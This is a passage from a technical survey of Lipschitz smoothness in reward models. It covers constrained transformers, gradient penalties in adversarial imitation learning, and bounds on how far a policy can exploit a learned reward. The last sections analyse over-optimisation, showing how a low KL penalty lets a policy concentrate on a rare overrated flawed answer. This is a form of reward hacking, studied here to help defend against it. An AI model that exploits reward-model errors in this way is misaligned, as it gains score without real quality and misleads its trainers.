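### Attention layers with a known constant

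Kim and colleagues propose a different attention formula, which weights tokens by how close they are instead of by their dot product:

$$\text{weight of } j \text{ for } i \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{\|W x_i - W x_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where W is a learned matrix and d is the width of the attention head, one of the units that compute attention in parallel. In the example, the tokens at 10 and −10 now get almost no weight from the token at 0. Moving that token to 0.1 changes its output by about 0.1. A widely spread set of tokens no longer makes the output steep, because the distant tokens drop out of the average.

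This layer has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, but the constant is not small. For a single head of width 64, a text of 1,000 tokens and matrices of norm 1, the upper bound is about 74. This bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, keep the dot product but turn attention into a step of gradient descent on a convex function. If the step is short enough, it cannot increase the distance between two points. On the function cx²/2, for example, a step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηc, which lies between −1 and 1 as long as ηc is between 0 and 2. Furuya and colleagues derive the corresponding limit on the step size for attention from the largest vectors the layer can receive.

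Furuya and colleagues treat the input as a query, which is one token's vector, and a context, which is the distribution of all the tokens' vectors. The whole transformer is 1-Lipschitz in the query and, under the Wasserstein-1 distance between contexts, C-Lipschitz in the context for some finite C. They prove that transformers of this kind can approximate any function that satisfies the same two bounds on a closed and bounded set, however many tokens the context contains.

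For a reward model that reads its score at the last token, the limit of 1 covers only changes to that token. Edits elsewhere in the response change the context, so C limits their effect on the score. In a response of 500 tokens, moving one token's vector by a distance of 1 moves the distribution by at most 1/500. If changing "safe" to "unsafe" moves the vector that far and should lower the reward by 3, C must be at least 1,500. The theorem does not rule out a constant this large, but it covers only what the network can represent, so training may not find such a solution.

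### Training with a limit on every matrix

The most direct evidence on training comes from Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They take the distance between two inputs to be the largest difference at any token position, and measure the size of a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Their transformer differs from a standard one in several ways:

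- A standard layer adds its output to its input, which can double distances even if the layer itself is 1-Lipschitz. Newhouse and colleagues take a weighted average instead, with most of the weight on the input.
- They divide the dot products in attention by the vectors' dimension instead of its square root, and the attention output by 3. Attention is then 1-Lipschitz for inputs of size 1 or less.
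- They remove the normalisation layers and rescale the activation function so that its slope never exceeds 1.
- After every training step, they cap the size of the embeddings at 1 and apply a limit to the norm of every other weight matrix.

They compared several ways to enforce the limit on the matrices. Spectral normalisation shrinks all of a matrix's singular values together, even if only one is too large. A new method, the spectral soft cap, mostly shrinks the large ones. It replaces each singular value s with s − αs³ and then applies s + αs³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a value of 2 falls to 1.37, while a value of 0.1 hardly changes.

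The optimiser matters because each training step can push a matrix past its limit. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each weight's step separately and does not control the spectral norm of the whole update. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so the norm of the update is at most the learning rate η. Even ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − λη at each step, then imposes a firm limit. The norm after a step is at most

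$$(1 - \lambda\eta)\,\|W\| + \eta,$$

which is no larger than ‖W‖ once ‖W‖ reaches 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts with a norm below 10 can never exceed it. For the soft cap, Newhouse and colleagues calculate the α that cancels the largest possible growth from one Muon step.

In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon reached lower losses with lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two of the image classifiers both had about 45% accuracy, but the bound was 15.2 for the one trained with Muon and the soft cap, and 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. The Muon classifier also lost accuracy more slowly under adversarial changes to the images.

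A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, against 1.47 for a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. The results were much worse for the transformers with 145 million parameters that they trained on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

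| Limit on matrix norms | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard design | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, with the soft cap | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the standard model therefore took an enormous bound and four times as much training data. The limits did stabilise training, as the constrained models trained without the normalisation layers that usually keep transformers stable. The modified design diverged when trained without the limits.

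### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ says

Newhouse and colleagues calculate this bound by assuming the worst case at every layer. They first work out how large the activations could become if each layer stretched them as far as its weights permit. They then bound each layer's slope for activations of that size and combine the results.

For example, a block of two matrices with norms of 16 can stretch a distance by a factor of 256. If a network has 24 such blocks and each contributes 1/24 of the weighted average, the factor per block is 23/24 + 256/24, or about 11.6, and the factor for all 24 is more than 10²⁵. Attention raises the total much further, because its slope grows roughly with the square of its inputs' size and the calculation allows for astronomically large inputs. But in a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ was only 160.

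A simple argument can give a far lower limit for real texts. Suppose a reward model scores every text between −20 and 20, and the two most similar embeddings in its vocabulary are 0.01 apart. Two different texts of the same length are then at least 0.01 apart, so their rewards cannot differ by more than 40/0.01, or 4,000, per unit of distance. This holds for any weights that keep the scores in that range. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ adds no information, and dividing the rewards by it would round them all to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

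The model with a bound of 10 is more informative because that bound does limit the output. Its low accuracy suggests that a tight bound substantially reduces accuracy at this scale, but a reward model might lose less because it produces one number instead of a probability for every possible next token. Developers also start reward models from pretrained language models, whereas Newhouse and colleagues constrained their models from the start of training. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy a pretrained model would lose if someone shrank its matrices afterwards.

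### Gradient penalties on text

A gradient penalty would not require changes to the pretrained architecture. We can differentiate a reward with respect to the embeddings, but the standard penalty samples points on the line between two inputs. The midpoint between the embeddings of "safe" and "harmful" is usually not the embedding of any token, and the midpoint between two answers is a sequence of such vectors.

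The penalty makes sense even if the points on the line are not texts, because a limit on the gradient along the whole line limits the difference in reward between the two real texts at its ends. Any 1-Lipschitz scoring of real texts can also be extended to the points in between without becoming steeper. In practice, however, a pretrained model has not learned to process these blends, and training effort would go toward inputs that no policy can produce.

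Differences in length are a further problem. To blend an answer of 40 tokens with one of 300, a developer could pad the shorter one with blanks, but most of the longer answer would then mix with padding. Even adding the single token "Yes" to the front of an answer shifts every later token by one position, so two nearly identical answers differ almost everywhere when compared position by position.

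The penalty's second differentiation also takes a lot of compute and memory for a model with billions of weights. Software has to store intermediate results from both differentiations, and long responses add to the compute and memory needed.

A penalty on pairs of real texts would avoid the blends and the second differentiation. For responses y and y′, it could be

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{|r(x,y) - r(x,y')|}{d(y,y')} - 1\right)^2.$$

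This works for texts of different lengths if the distance d does. However, Petzka and colleagues found that a similar penalty was very unstable on random pairs of images. Closer pairs would test the limit more severely, but for some of them, such as two texts giving a correct and an incorrect dose, the penalty would work against the preference data.

### Measuring sensitivity

Developers can also measure how fast a reward changes without limiting that rate. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) reports such measurements for reward functions that score images. The researchers generated images in steps with SD-Turbo, an image model, and divided differences in reward by distances between the model's internal representations of the images. The largest ratio for each reward function was between 0.0018 and 0.0025, and the mean ratios were 8 to 14 times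 smaller.

The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, since a pair outside the sample could have a larger one. The paper presents the largest ratios as Lipschitz constants and concludes that Lipschitz continuity is a universal property of these rewards, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. All the images came from a model that had not yet trained on the rewards, so the sample may miss images the model would produce after such training. The small ratios are also hard to interpret without knowing the typical distance between images. If two images are 1,000 units apart, a ratio of 0.002 allows their rewards to differ by 2.

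For text, a developer can run a simple test by paraphrasing a response and comparing the two scores. They could also train on such pairs by adding the squared difference between the scores to the loss. This training affects different pairs than a Lipschitz constraint does. "Take two tablets a day" and "The daily dose is two tablets" share few words in the same positions, so a limit based on embeddings or edits might permit a large difference in reward, while paraphrase training pushes the difference towards zero. Changing "two" to "twenty" produces a text that is close to the original but not a paraphrase, so a Lipschitz limit would restrict the change in reward and the training term would not.

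Paraphrase training therefore avoids the conflict between smoothness and correct answers, provided that the paraphrases preserve the meaning. But it gives no guarantee for rewrites outside the training set. A test that records only accuracy also doesn't measure the slope. If paraphrasing reduces the margin between a good and a bad answer from 5 to 1, the model still ranks them correctly, so its accuracy stays the same.

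### Smoothness between neighbouring tokens

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains reward models to change their scores gradually as they read a response. An ordinary reward model can output a number after every token, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the last one, and the others are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds the penalty

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(r_{k-1} - r_k\right)^2,$$

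where r_k is the score after token k. During training, the later score in each pair serves as a fixed target for the earlier one. A second penalty pulls every intermediate score towards the final score. Together they are meant to make each score an estimate of the final reward, given the response so far, which is what a value function provides in reinforcement learning.

The table compares ordinary reward models with Nikulkov's. Jumpiness is the mean squared change in score from one token to the next. Halfway accuracy is how often the model picks the better of two responses after reading half of each.

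| Starting model | Training | Jumpiness | Halfway accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary | 4.27 | 52.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | With both penalties | 0.23 | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | Ordinary | 0.99 | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | With both penalties | 0.01 | 88.9% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 9.18 | 51.1% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With both penalties | 0.06 | 84.7% | 92.5% |

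The scores became much smoother with almost no change in final accuracy. This may be partly because the penalty mainly removes noise from intermediate scores, which don't affect the ordinary loss. It also still allows sharp changes at important tokens. When a response listing the Fibonacci numbers had 10 instead of 8, the score from Nikulkov's model dropped sharply at the error.

A mean squared change can hide such jumps. If the score of a 500-token response changes by 3 at one token and stays constant elsewhere, the mean is only 0.018. A strict limit of s on every change would be a Lipschitz bound under an unusual distance. This distance is the number of tokens deleted from the end of one response plus the number then added to produce the other. Two 100-token responses that differ only in their last token are 2 apart, so their rewards could differ by at most 2s. If they differ only in their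 first token, they are 200 apart and the limit is 200s. A wrong word near the start of a response could therefore change the reward far more than the same word near the end.

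## Imitation learning with rewards that are not Lipschitz

Robot control avoids several of the problems that text causes. A robot's state, such as its joint angles and speeds, and its action are both lists of numbers, so Euclidean distance applies directly. The networks that score its behaviour are usually small and have no attention layers, and developers can measure or penalise their slope at any input. Experiments with simulated robots therefore test fairly directly what happens when a policy learns from a reward with no limit on its slope.

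### A discriminator as the reward

Imitation learning trains a policy from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A small mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it has no expert action to copy and makes larger mistakes.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove that this loss can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and its square is 10,000. For generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), their bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. The two bounds measure imitation error differently, so comparing them does not prove that GAIL is always better.

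GAIL trains a discriminator D(s, a) to estimate the probability that action a in state s came from the expert and not from the policy. The policy's reward is usually

$$r(s, a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s, a)\big),$$

which is 0.01 when D is 0.01, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 4.6 when D is 0.99. The two networks train in alternation, as in a GAN and as in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*. But the policy receives only the value of the reward, because nobody can differentiate through an unknown environment.

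### How a steep reward affects the policy

A steep reward can still do harm through the value function, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted sum of all rewards after taking action a in state s. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) describe this problem in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

Their discriminators learned from ten expert recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each, few enough for a network to memorise. A network that does so gives those pairs a probability D near 1 and everything around them a probability near 0. If D falls from 0.99 to 0.01 over a distance of 0.01, the reward falls by 4.6, an average slope of about 460. A policy that comes closer to the expert's behaviour then earns almost no extra reward until it nearly matches a memorised pair.

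The value function learns from the reward by bootstrapping. In its simplest form, the training target for Q(s, a) is

$$r(s, a) + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. A narrow peak in the reward makes a narrow peak in the target, which the network can easily misjudge. The wrong estimate then becomes part of the target for earlier states. The policy learns by following the gradient of Q with respect to the action, so it climbs towards whatever false peaks Q contains.

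Some methods instead add up the rewards that the policy collected over a long stretch of an episode. One peak among a thousand rewards hardly changes the total, so Blondé and colleagues expected bootstrapping to be more fragile.

### Training with and without a gradient penalty

The main experiments used an off-policy version of GAIL, which stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. This method can cut interaction with the environment by a factor of up to 100, but it relies on bootstrapping. The tasks ranged from balancing a double pendulum, with 11 numbers in the state and one in the action, to controlling a humanoid, with 376 in the state and 17 in the action. The others were controlling a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Each result combines five runs of 12 or 48 hours.

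Without a gradient penalty, the policies collected almost no reward from the environment. Spectral normalisation of the discriminator helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the policies were still far worse than the expert. With the gradient penalty, the policies performed almost as well as the expert, and label smoothing added almost nothing. The gradient penalty made a large difference in every task except the pendulum.

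A one-sided penalty, which penalises only slopes above 1, worked about as well as the two-sided one. Pushing the slope towards 0 worked badly unless the penalty had a very small weight. Zero-centred penalties work well in some GANs, but a strong one would leave the policy here with an almost flat reward.

Blondé and colleagues also tried two methods of rescaling the value function's targets. Neither helped, and both worsened performance on the hopper and walker tasks. They attribute this to outdated statistics, since the reward keeps changing during training. Even with current statistics, rescaling would not remove the reward's peaks, because multiplying a reward by a constant leaves each peak just as narrow.

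Smoothing the value function Q directly was not enough either. All the main experiments added a little noise to the action a′ in the training target, which pushes similar actions towards similar values. Blondé and colleagues show that small noise acts much like a gradient penalty on Q, but only with respect to the action. Policies trained with this noise but without a penalty on the discriminator still failed.

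However, policies trained on-policy, using only fresh experience and no bootstrapping, reached peak performance without the penalty. The ant and the cheetah reached it sooner without the penalty, while the hopper, the walker and the humanoid did better with it. This fits the explanation that bootstrapping magnifies the harm from a steep reward, but the two versions of GAIL also differ in other ways. Language models usually train on fresh responses from the current policy, so the on-policy result is probably more relevant to them.

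One comparison used a reward that did not change during policy training. Random expert distillation trains a network on the expert's data in advance, then uses it to reward the policy for behaviour that resembles the data. In every task, the policy stopped improving well short of the expert. Once it was similar enough to the expert, its rewards were all nearly equal, and it simply stayed upright until time ran out. The experiment shows that a frozen reward can fail by being too flat where the policy ends up, but it does not separate the effect of freezing the reward from the effect of its slope, because this reward had no gradient penalty.

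### Where the penalty applies

Blondé and colleagues compared three places to penalise the discriminator's gradient: on lines between expert and policy data, around expert data, and around policy data. Penalising it on the lines gave the best results overall and the steadiest training. Penalising it around expert or policy data was also much better than no penalty, but performance sometimes became erratic after peaking.

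They suggest that the lines give the policy a gradual slope to climb towards the expert. The lines also shorten as the policy improves, which keeps the penalty on the region that still matters. The other two methods add noise with a fixed variance of 10 in each coordinate.

That noise is very large compared with the environments' observations, which lie between −5 and 5. For the cheetah's 23 state and action coordinates, it typically moves a point by a distance of about 15. Blondé and colleagues point out that penalties centred on the expert and on the policy therefore cover almost the same region. The comparison is evidence against penalising points across such a large region. A penalty close to the expert data, where the peaks are, might work better than either version they tested.

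They also report that how consistently the reward's slope stayed within the limit strongly predicted the policy's performance. Meeting the constraint may improve performance, but good performance could also make the constraint easier to meet, because a good policy stays near the expert data, where the penalty on the lines has had the most chance to flatten the discriminator.

There is a further complication, because the penalty limits the slope of the probability D and not the slope of the reward. By the chain rule,

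$$\|\nabla r\| = \frac{\|\nabla D\|}{1 - D}.$$

If D has a slope of 1, the reward's slope is 1.01 where D is 0.01, 2 where D is 0.5 and 100 where D is 0.99. An untrained policy mostly gets values of D near 0, so its reward is smoothest at the start of training. An alternative reward, log D, has slope ‖∇D‖/D, which is 100 where D is 0.01. Blondé and colleagues attribute the poor results they got with log D to this.

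Limiting the slope of the discriminator's logit h, its output before the sigmoid, would avoid the problem. The usual reward, log(1 + eʰ), never changes faster than h does, and neither does log D.

### The slope of the value function

To explain why a smooth reward helps, Blondé and colleagues derive a bound on the slope of the value function. They assume that the environment and the policy are deterministic and differentiable, and that the reward has a Lipschitz constant of at most L for all states and actions. Let A be the largest norm of the environment's derivative, and B the largest norm of the policy's. Their bound for an endless episode is

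$$\|\nabla Q\| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2 M}}, \qquad M = A^2 \max(1, B^2),$$

provided that γ²M is below 1.

This bound is wrong in general. The proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares, which is too small when the terms have the same sign. For example, (3 + 4)² is 49, but 3² + 4² is 25. Suppose the state is a single number that never changes, the reward is L times that number, and the policy always takes the same action. Then M = 1, and with γ = 0.99 the formula gives a slope of at most 7.1L. But raising the state by 1 raises every future reward by L, so the true slope is L/(1 − γ), or 100L.

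A simpler argument gives a correct bound. Start the same policy in two states that are a distance d apart, and suppose that each step multiplies the distance between them by at most C. After k steps the states are at most Cᵏd apart, so their rewards differ by at most LCᵏd. Discounting and adding up these differences gives a slope of at most

$$L\left(1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \cdots\right) = \frac{L}{1 - \gamma C}$$

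if γC is below 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove a bound of this form in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their version allows random environments and uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the distributions of next states are. In the example with the constant state, C = 1 and the bound is exactly 100L.

If γC is above 1, the sum grows with the length of the episode. The table gives the bound for L = 1 and γ = 0.99.

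| C | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15 | about 57,000 | about 10³⁸ |

A policy that corrects small disturbances brings nearby states closer together, which keeps C low. But in some states a tiny difference determines whether a walking robot falls, and there C can be well above 1. Episodes in these experiments last up to 1,000 steps, so even a reward with a slope of 1 may not guarantee a smooth value function. Halving the reward's slope halves the bound, whatever C is, but a bound this large barely limits the value function's actual slope.

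### Half a million agents

Blondé and colleagues call a Lipschitz reward a "sine qua non" for off-policy imitation, although they limit the claim to their own computational setting. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the question far more widely in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of design choices at random. Five of the tasks were locomotion, and in the other five a robot hand turned a pen, opened a door or used a hammer. The demonstrations came from humans in two of the hand tasks and from trained agents in the rest.

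Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, on par with dropout and weight decay, which are standard methods against overfitting and do not target the slope with respect to the input.

Orsini and colleagues got excellent results for the hopper, the walker, the cheetah and the ant with no regulariser. Blondé and colleagues had found that policies for these same robots learned almost nothing without the gradient penalty. Off-policy imitation therefore does not always require an explicit constraint.

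The discriminator's learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 0.000001, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A discriminator that learns so slowly has less chance to form sharp peaks around the expert data. With spectral normalisation, a gradient penalty, dropout or weight decay, the rate mattered much less. So a gradient penalty may be unnecessary for someone who can try many settings, but very useful otherwise.

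Regularisation mattered more for the humanoid and the robot hand, and also with human demonstrations, which Orsini and colleagues think are easier to overfit. Reward models could similarly overfit human preference data, although two robot tasks are weak evidence for that.

The two studies also disagree about spectral normalisation, which hardly helped in Blondé and colleagues' study but was the best method in the other. In theory it suits these discriminators well, because they have only fully connected layers and so avoid the error with convolutions. With activations such as ReLU, the logit is then 1-Lipschitz for all inputs, and so are the usual rewards computed from it. Blondé and colleagues tested spectral normalisation in far fewer configurations, so its poor result may come from the other settings.

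Blondé and colleagues' explanation for the failure of log D also looks weaker after the larger study. After correcting for differences in episode length, Orsini and colleagues found log D only marginally worse than the best reward on tasks with demonstrations from trained agents. Blondé and colleagues had made a similar correction, so it is unclear why log D did so badly in their experiments.

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, and dropout trains the network to give similar outputs when parts of its input or hidden layers are missing. They add that methods that explicitly limit the slope were always among the best.

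This reply is plausible, and it could cover the low learning rate too, since a network that changes slowly may stay smooth. But it weakens the original claim that the gradient penalty itself was necessary. It also needs evidence about the slope of the rewards, whereas Orsini and colleagues ranked their agents by performance. The reply would fail if successful discriminators without a regulariser turned out to be steep, but if they were all fairly flat, the case for smooth rewards would be stronger than either study makes it.

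### Wasserstein imitation

The discriminators in these experiments output probabilities, and their losses do not estimate a Wasserstein distance. Xu and colleagues also describe a Wasserstein version of GAIL, in which the discriminator approximates a 1-Lipschitz function and the policy is trained to reduce the gap in average score. As with images, the largest gap a network achieves only approximates the Wasserstein distance.

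A small Wasserstein distance guarantees good performance only if the task's true reward is itself Lipschitz. Let ρ_E and ρ_π be the distributions of states and actions that the expert and the policy visit, with later steps counting for less. If the true reward has a Lipschitz constant of K, duality gives

$$V_E - V_\pi \le \frac{K}{1 - \gamma}\, W(\rho_E, \rho_\pi),$$

where V is the expected discounted sum of true rewards. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the policy is at most 10 points worse than the expert. But many tasks have sharp rewards. If a robot hand earns 1 point for grasping a door handle and nothing for closing a centimetre short of it, K is at least 100 per metre.

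Xu and colleagues' bound for ordinary GAIL requires only that the true reward is bounded and that a divergence such as Jensen-Shannon is small, so it holds even when the reward is not Lipschitz. As in GANs, that divergence gives a poor training signal when the expert's data and the learner's data do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance still reflects how close the two sets of data are, but its guarantee is weak for tasks in which coming close without succeeding earns no reward.

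Xu and colleagues show that limiting the discriminator, like limiting a GAN critic, helps with generalising from few examples but makes differences harder to detect. Their guarantee needs a lot of data however limited the discriminator is. If every score lies between −Δ and Δ, the largest possible gap is 2Δ. With 500 independent examples and 95% confidence, one term of the error bound is 1.03Δ, before adding the terms for the discriminator's complexity.

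Using a Wasserstein critic's score as a reward creates another difficulty. The critic's loss, like a reward model's, stays the same if a constant is added to every score, but that constant can completely change what the policy learns when episodes vary in length. Suppose an episode ends when a walking robot falls, and each step scores −3. Falling after 10 steps gives a total of −30, while walking for 1,000 steps gives −3,000, so the policy does better by falling. If 5 is added to every score, the totals become 20 and 2,000, and the policy does better by walking. Ordinary GAIL has a related bias, since the reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, which favors long episodes, and the reward log D is always negative, which favors short ones.

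The scale of the score also changes during training. A 1-Lipschitz critic can give very low scores to a policy far from the expert, and the range of scores shrinks as the policy improves. A gradient penalty exaggerates this, because the ideal critic's slope shrinks along with the Wasserstein distance. With a penalty weight of 10, the gap between the ideal critic's average scores for the expert and the policy falls from 40 to 2.2 when the distance falls from 20 to 2. If a developer adds the score to another reward, such as one for walking at a requested speed, the balance between the two shifts during training.

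*HumanMimic* (2023) adds a "soft boundary constraint" to the objective of a Wasserstein critic, meant to stabilise training and prevent mode collapse. The policy learned from human motion to control JAXON, a full-sized humanoid robot, in simulation. It could stand, recover from pushes, walk with bent or straight legs, and run. It also moved smoothly between these gaits as the requested speed changed, although the demonstrations contained no transitions. A Wasserstein critic with this added constraint can therefore provide a usable reward for a complicated body, at least in simulation.

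## Optimising a language model against a reward that is not Lipschitz

Developers usually train a language model against a reward model that was fitted to one set of responses and then frozen. Training moves the language model towards other responses, where the reward model may be less accurate. A Lipschitz condition can limit this loss of accuracy only if it applies to the reward model's error, not just its score.

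### From tested responses to the policy's responses

Let r be the learned reward, r* the true reward and e = r − r* the error. Suppose a developer has measured the average error on responses from some distribution D, such as the reward model's test data. If e has a Lipschitz constant of L, then for any policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \mathbb{E}_D[e] + L \, W(\pi, D).$$

This bound is the easy direction of Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, applied to the reward model's error instead of the critic. If the error averages 0.1 on the test data and has Lipschitz constant L = 2, and the Wasserstein distance between the test data and the policy's outputs is 0.5, then the policy's rewards are on average at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.1 too high.

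The unit of distance doesn't matter here. Multiplying every distance by ten divides L by ten and multiplies W by ten, so their product stays the same.

An average error of 0 can hide large errors that cancel. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore bound the average absolute error. For any α of at least 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| \le \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_D|e| + L \, W_\alpha(\pi, D),$$

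where W_α is the cost of a looser transport problem, in which the plan may use each tested response up to α times its normal share. Suppose the policy writes only one kind of response, which makes up a tenth of the test data. With α = 1, the plan has to pair most of the policy's responses with other kinds. With α = 10, it can pair them all with their own kind at no cost, and the bound is ten times the average error on the test data.

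Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare reward functions without training a policy on each one. When the number of states and actions is finite, they only need a limit on how much more often the policy reaches a situation than the test data does. In a continuous space, the best policy may visit only points that have zero probability under the test distribution. Two rewards could then agree on all the test data and differ without limit where the policy goes. To rule this out, they assume that both rewards are L-Lipschitz, so the difference between them has a constant of at most 2L. For a policy that writes one response to a prompt, their argument gives

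$$\text{regret} \le 2\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_D|e| + 4L \, W_\alpha.$$

Regret is the true reward lost by using the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. W_α is the larger of those two policies' distances from D. With α = 1, an average absolute error of 0.1, L = 1 and W_α = 0.5, the bound is 2.2, and nearly all of it comes from the Wasserstein term.

Their final theorem restates this bound using their own measure of distance between rewards, but the restatement contains an error that the bound above does not. It uses the constant L of the original rewards, while the proof applies L to rescaled ones. As stated, the theorem fails for rewards on a small enough scale, because shrinking both rewards shrinks the Wasserstein term faster than the regret.

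### The slope of the error

The error of a learned reward can be steeper or smoother than the reward itself, as with the two proofs discussed earlier. If the learned reward has Lipschitz constant K and the true reward has constant K*, the error's constant is between K* − K and K* + K. The two answers that differ in one digit need a constant of 59, so a 1-Lipschitz reward model would leave an error with a constant of at least 58.

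Measuring the slope of the learned reward is therefore not enough to determine L. A developer would need trustworthy scores for pairs of similar responses, and even those would give only a lower bound on L.

### Bounds that ignore distance

Other bounds need only a limit on the size of the error. If e always lies between −B and B, and D is now the distribution of the reference model's responses, then

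$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_D[e] \le 2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi, D) \le 2B \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D)},$$

where TV is the total variation distance and the second step is Pinsker's inequality. With B = 5 and a KL divergence of 0.02, the average error can rise by at most 1. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 10, which is the largest change possible anyway.

Real training goes far beyond that point. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared nine training methods, and the policies reached their best quality at KL divergences between 27 and 45. They use a different inequality, which holds for any λ > 0:

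$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{\lambda |e|}\right].$$

In the last expectation, the e with an exponent is the number 2.718. This bound needs no cap on the error, but the exponential weights large errors heavily even when they are rare. Nobody knows the last term in practice, because it depends on the true reward. Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant and use the KL divergence to judge how much to distrust the reward model.

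Suppose a policy learns to always give an answer in one particular wording, which the reference model uses once in 10,000 times. The total variation distance is 0.9999 and the KL divergence is 9.2, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound. But if all the reference model's answers lie within 0.05 of this wording and L is 1, the average error can rise by at most 0.05. The Lipschitz bound is weak, however, when the policy moves to a different kind of response rather than just changing its wording.

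### A rare answer with a high score

Suppose the reference model writes a certain flawed answer with probability 0.0001. All its other answers have a learned reward of 0. The flawed answer deserves 0 at best, but the reward model gives it 10. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. With β = 1, the flawed answer's share becomes

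$$\frac{0.0001 \, e^{10}}{0.0001 \, e^{10} + 0.9999} = \frac{2.2}{3.2} \approx 69\%.$$

The learned reward has gone up by 6.9 on average, but true quality has not improved. If the overrating were only 2, the share would be 0.07%. The table gives the share for several overratings and penalty weights.

| Overrating | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 69% |
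| 2 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 69% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A cap of 2 on the error is therefore safe at β = 1 but nearly useless at β = 0.05, a weight researchers have used in practice. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula for the loss in true reward. The formula includes the error e as exp(e/β), so lowering β exponentially increases the influence of large errors, until the overrated answers have nearly all the probability.

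A Lipschitz condition on the error limits how much higher the peak can be than the error nearby, rather than the height of the peak itself. If the flawed answer is 1 away from an accurately scored one and the Lipschitz constant L is 2, it can be overrated by at most 2. If L is 10, it can be overrated by 10, but then every answer within 0.5 of it is overrated by at least 5.

An error this wide is easier to find. If those neighbouring answers make up 1% of what the reference model writes, a random test of 1,000 responses will almost certainly include several of them. The same test has less than a 10% chance of including an isolated answer with probability 0.0001. But a wide error is also easier for the policy to reach. At β = 1, overrating 1% of the responses by 5 raises their share to 60%. Smoothness therefore helps here only if somebody tests the reward model and corrects the errors they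 find.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set up the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges, a second reward model learns from it, and the policy trains on the second one. This makes it cheap to measure supposedly true quality throughout training. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold reward first rises like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declines. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning is

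$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

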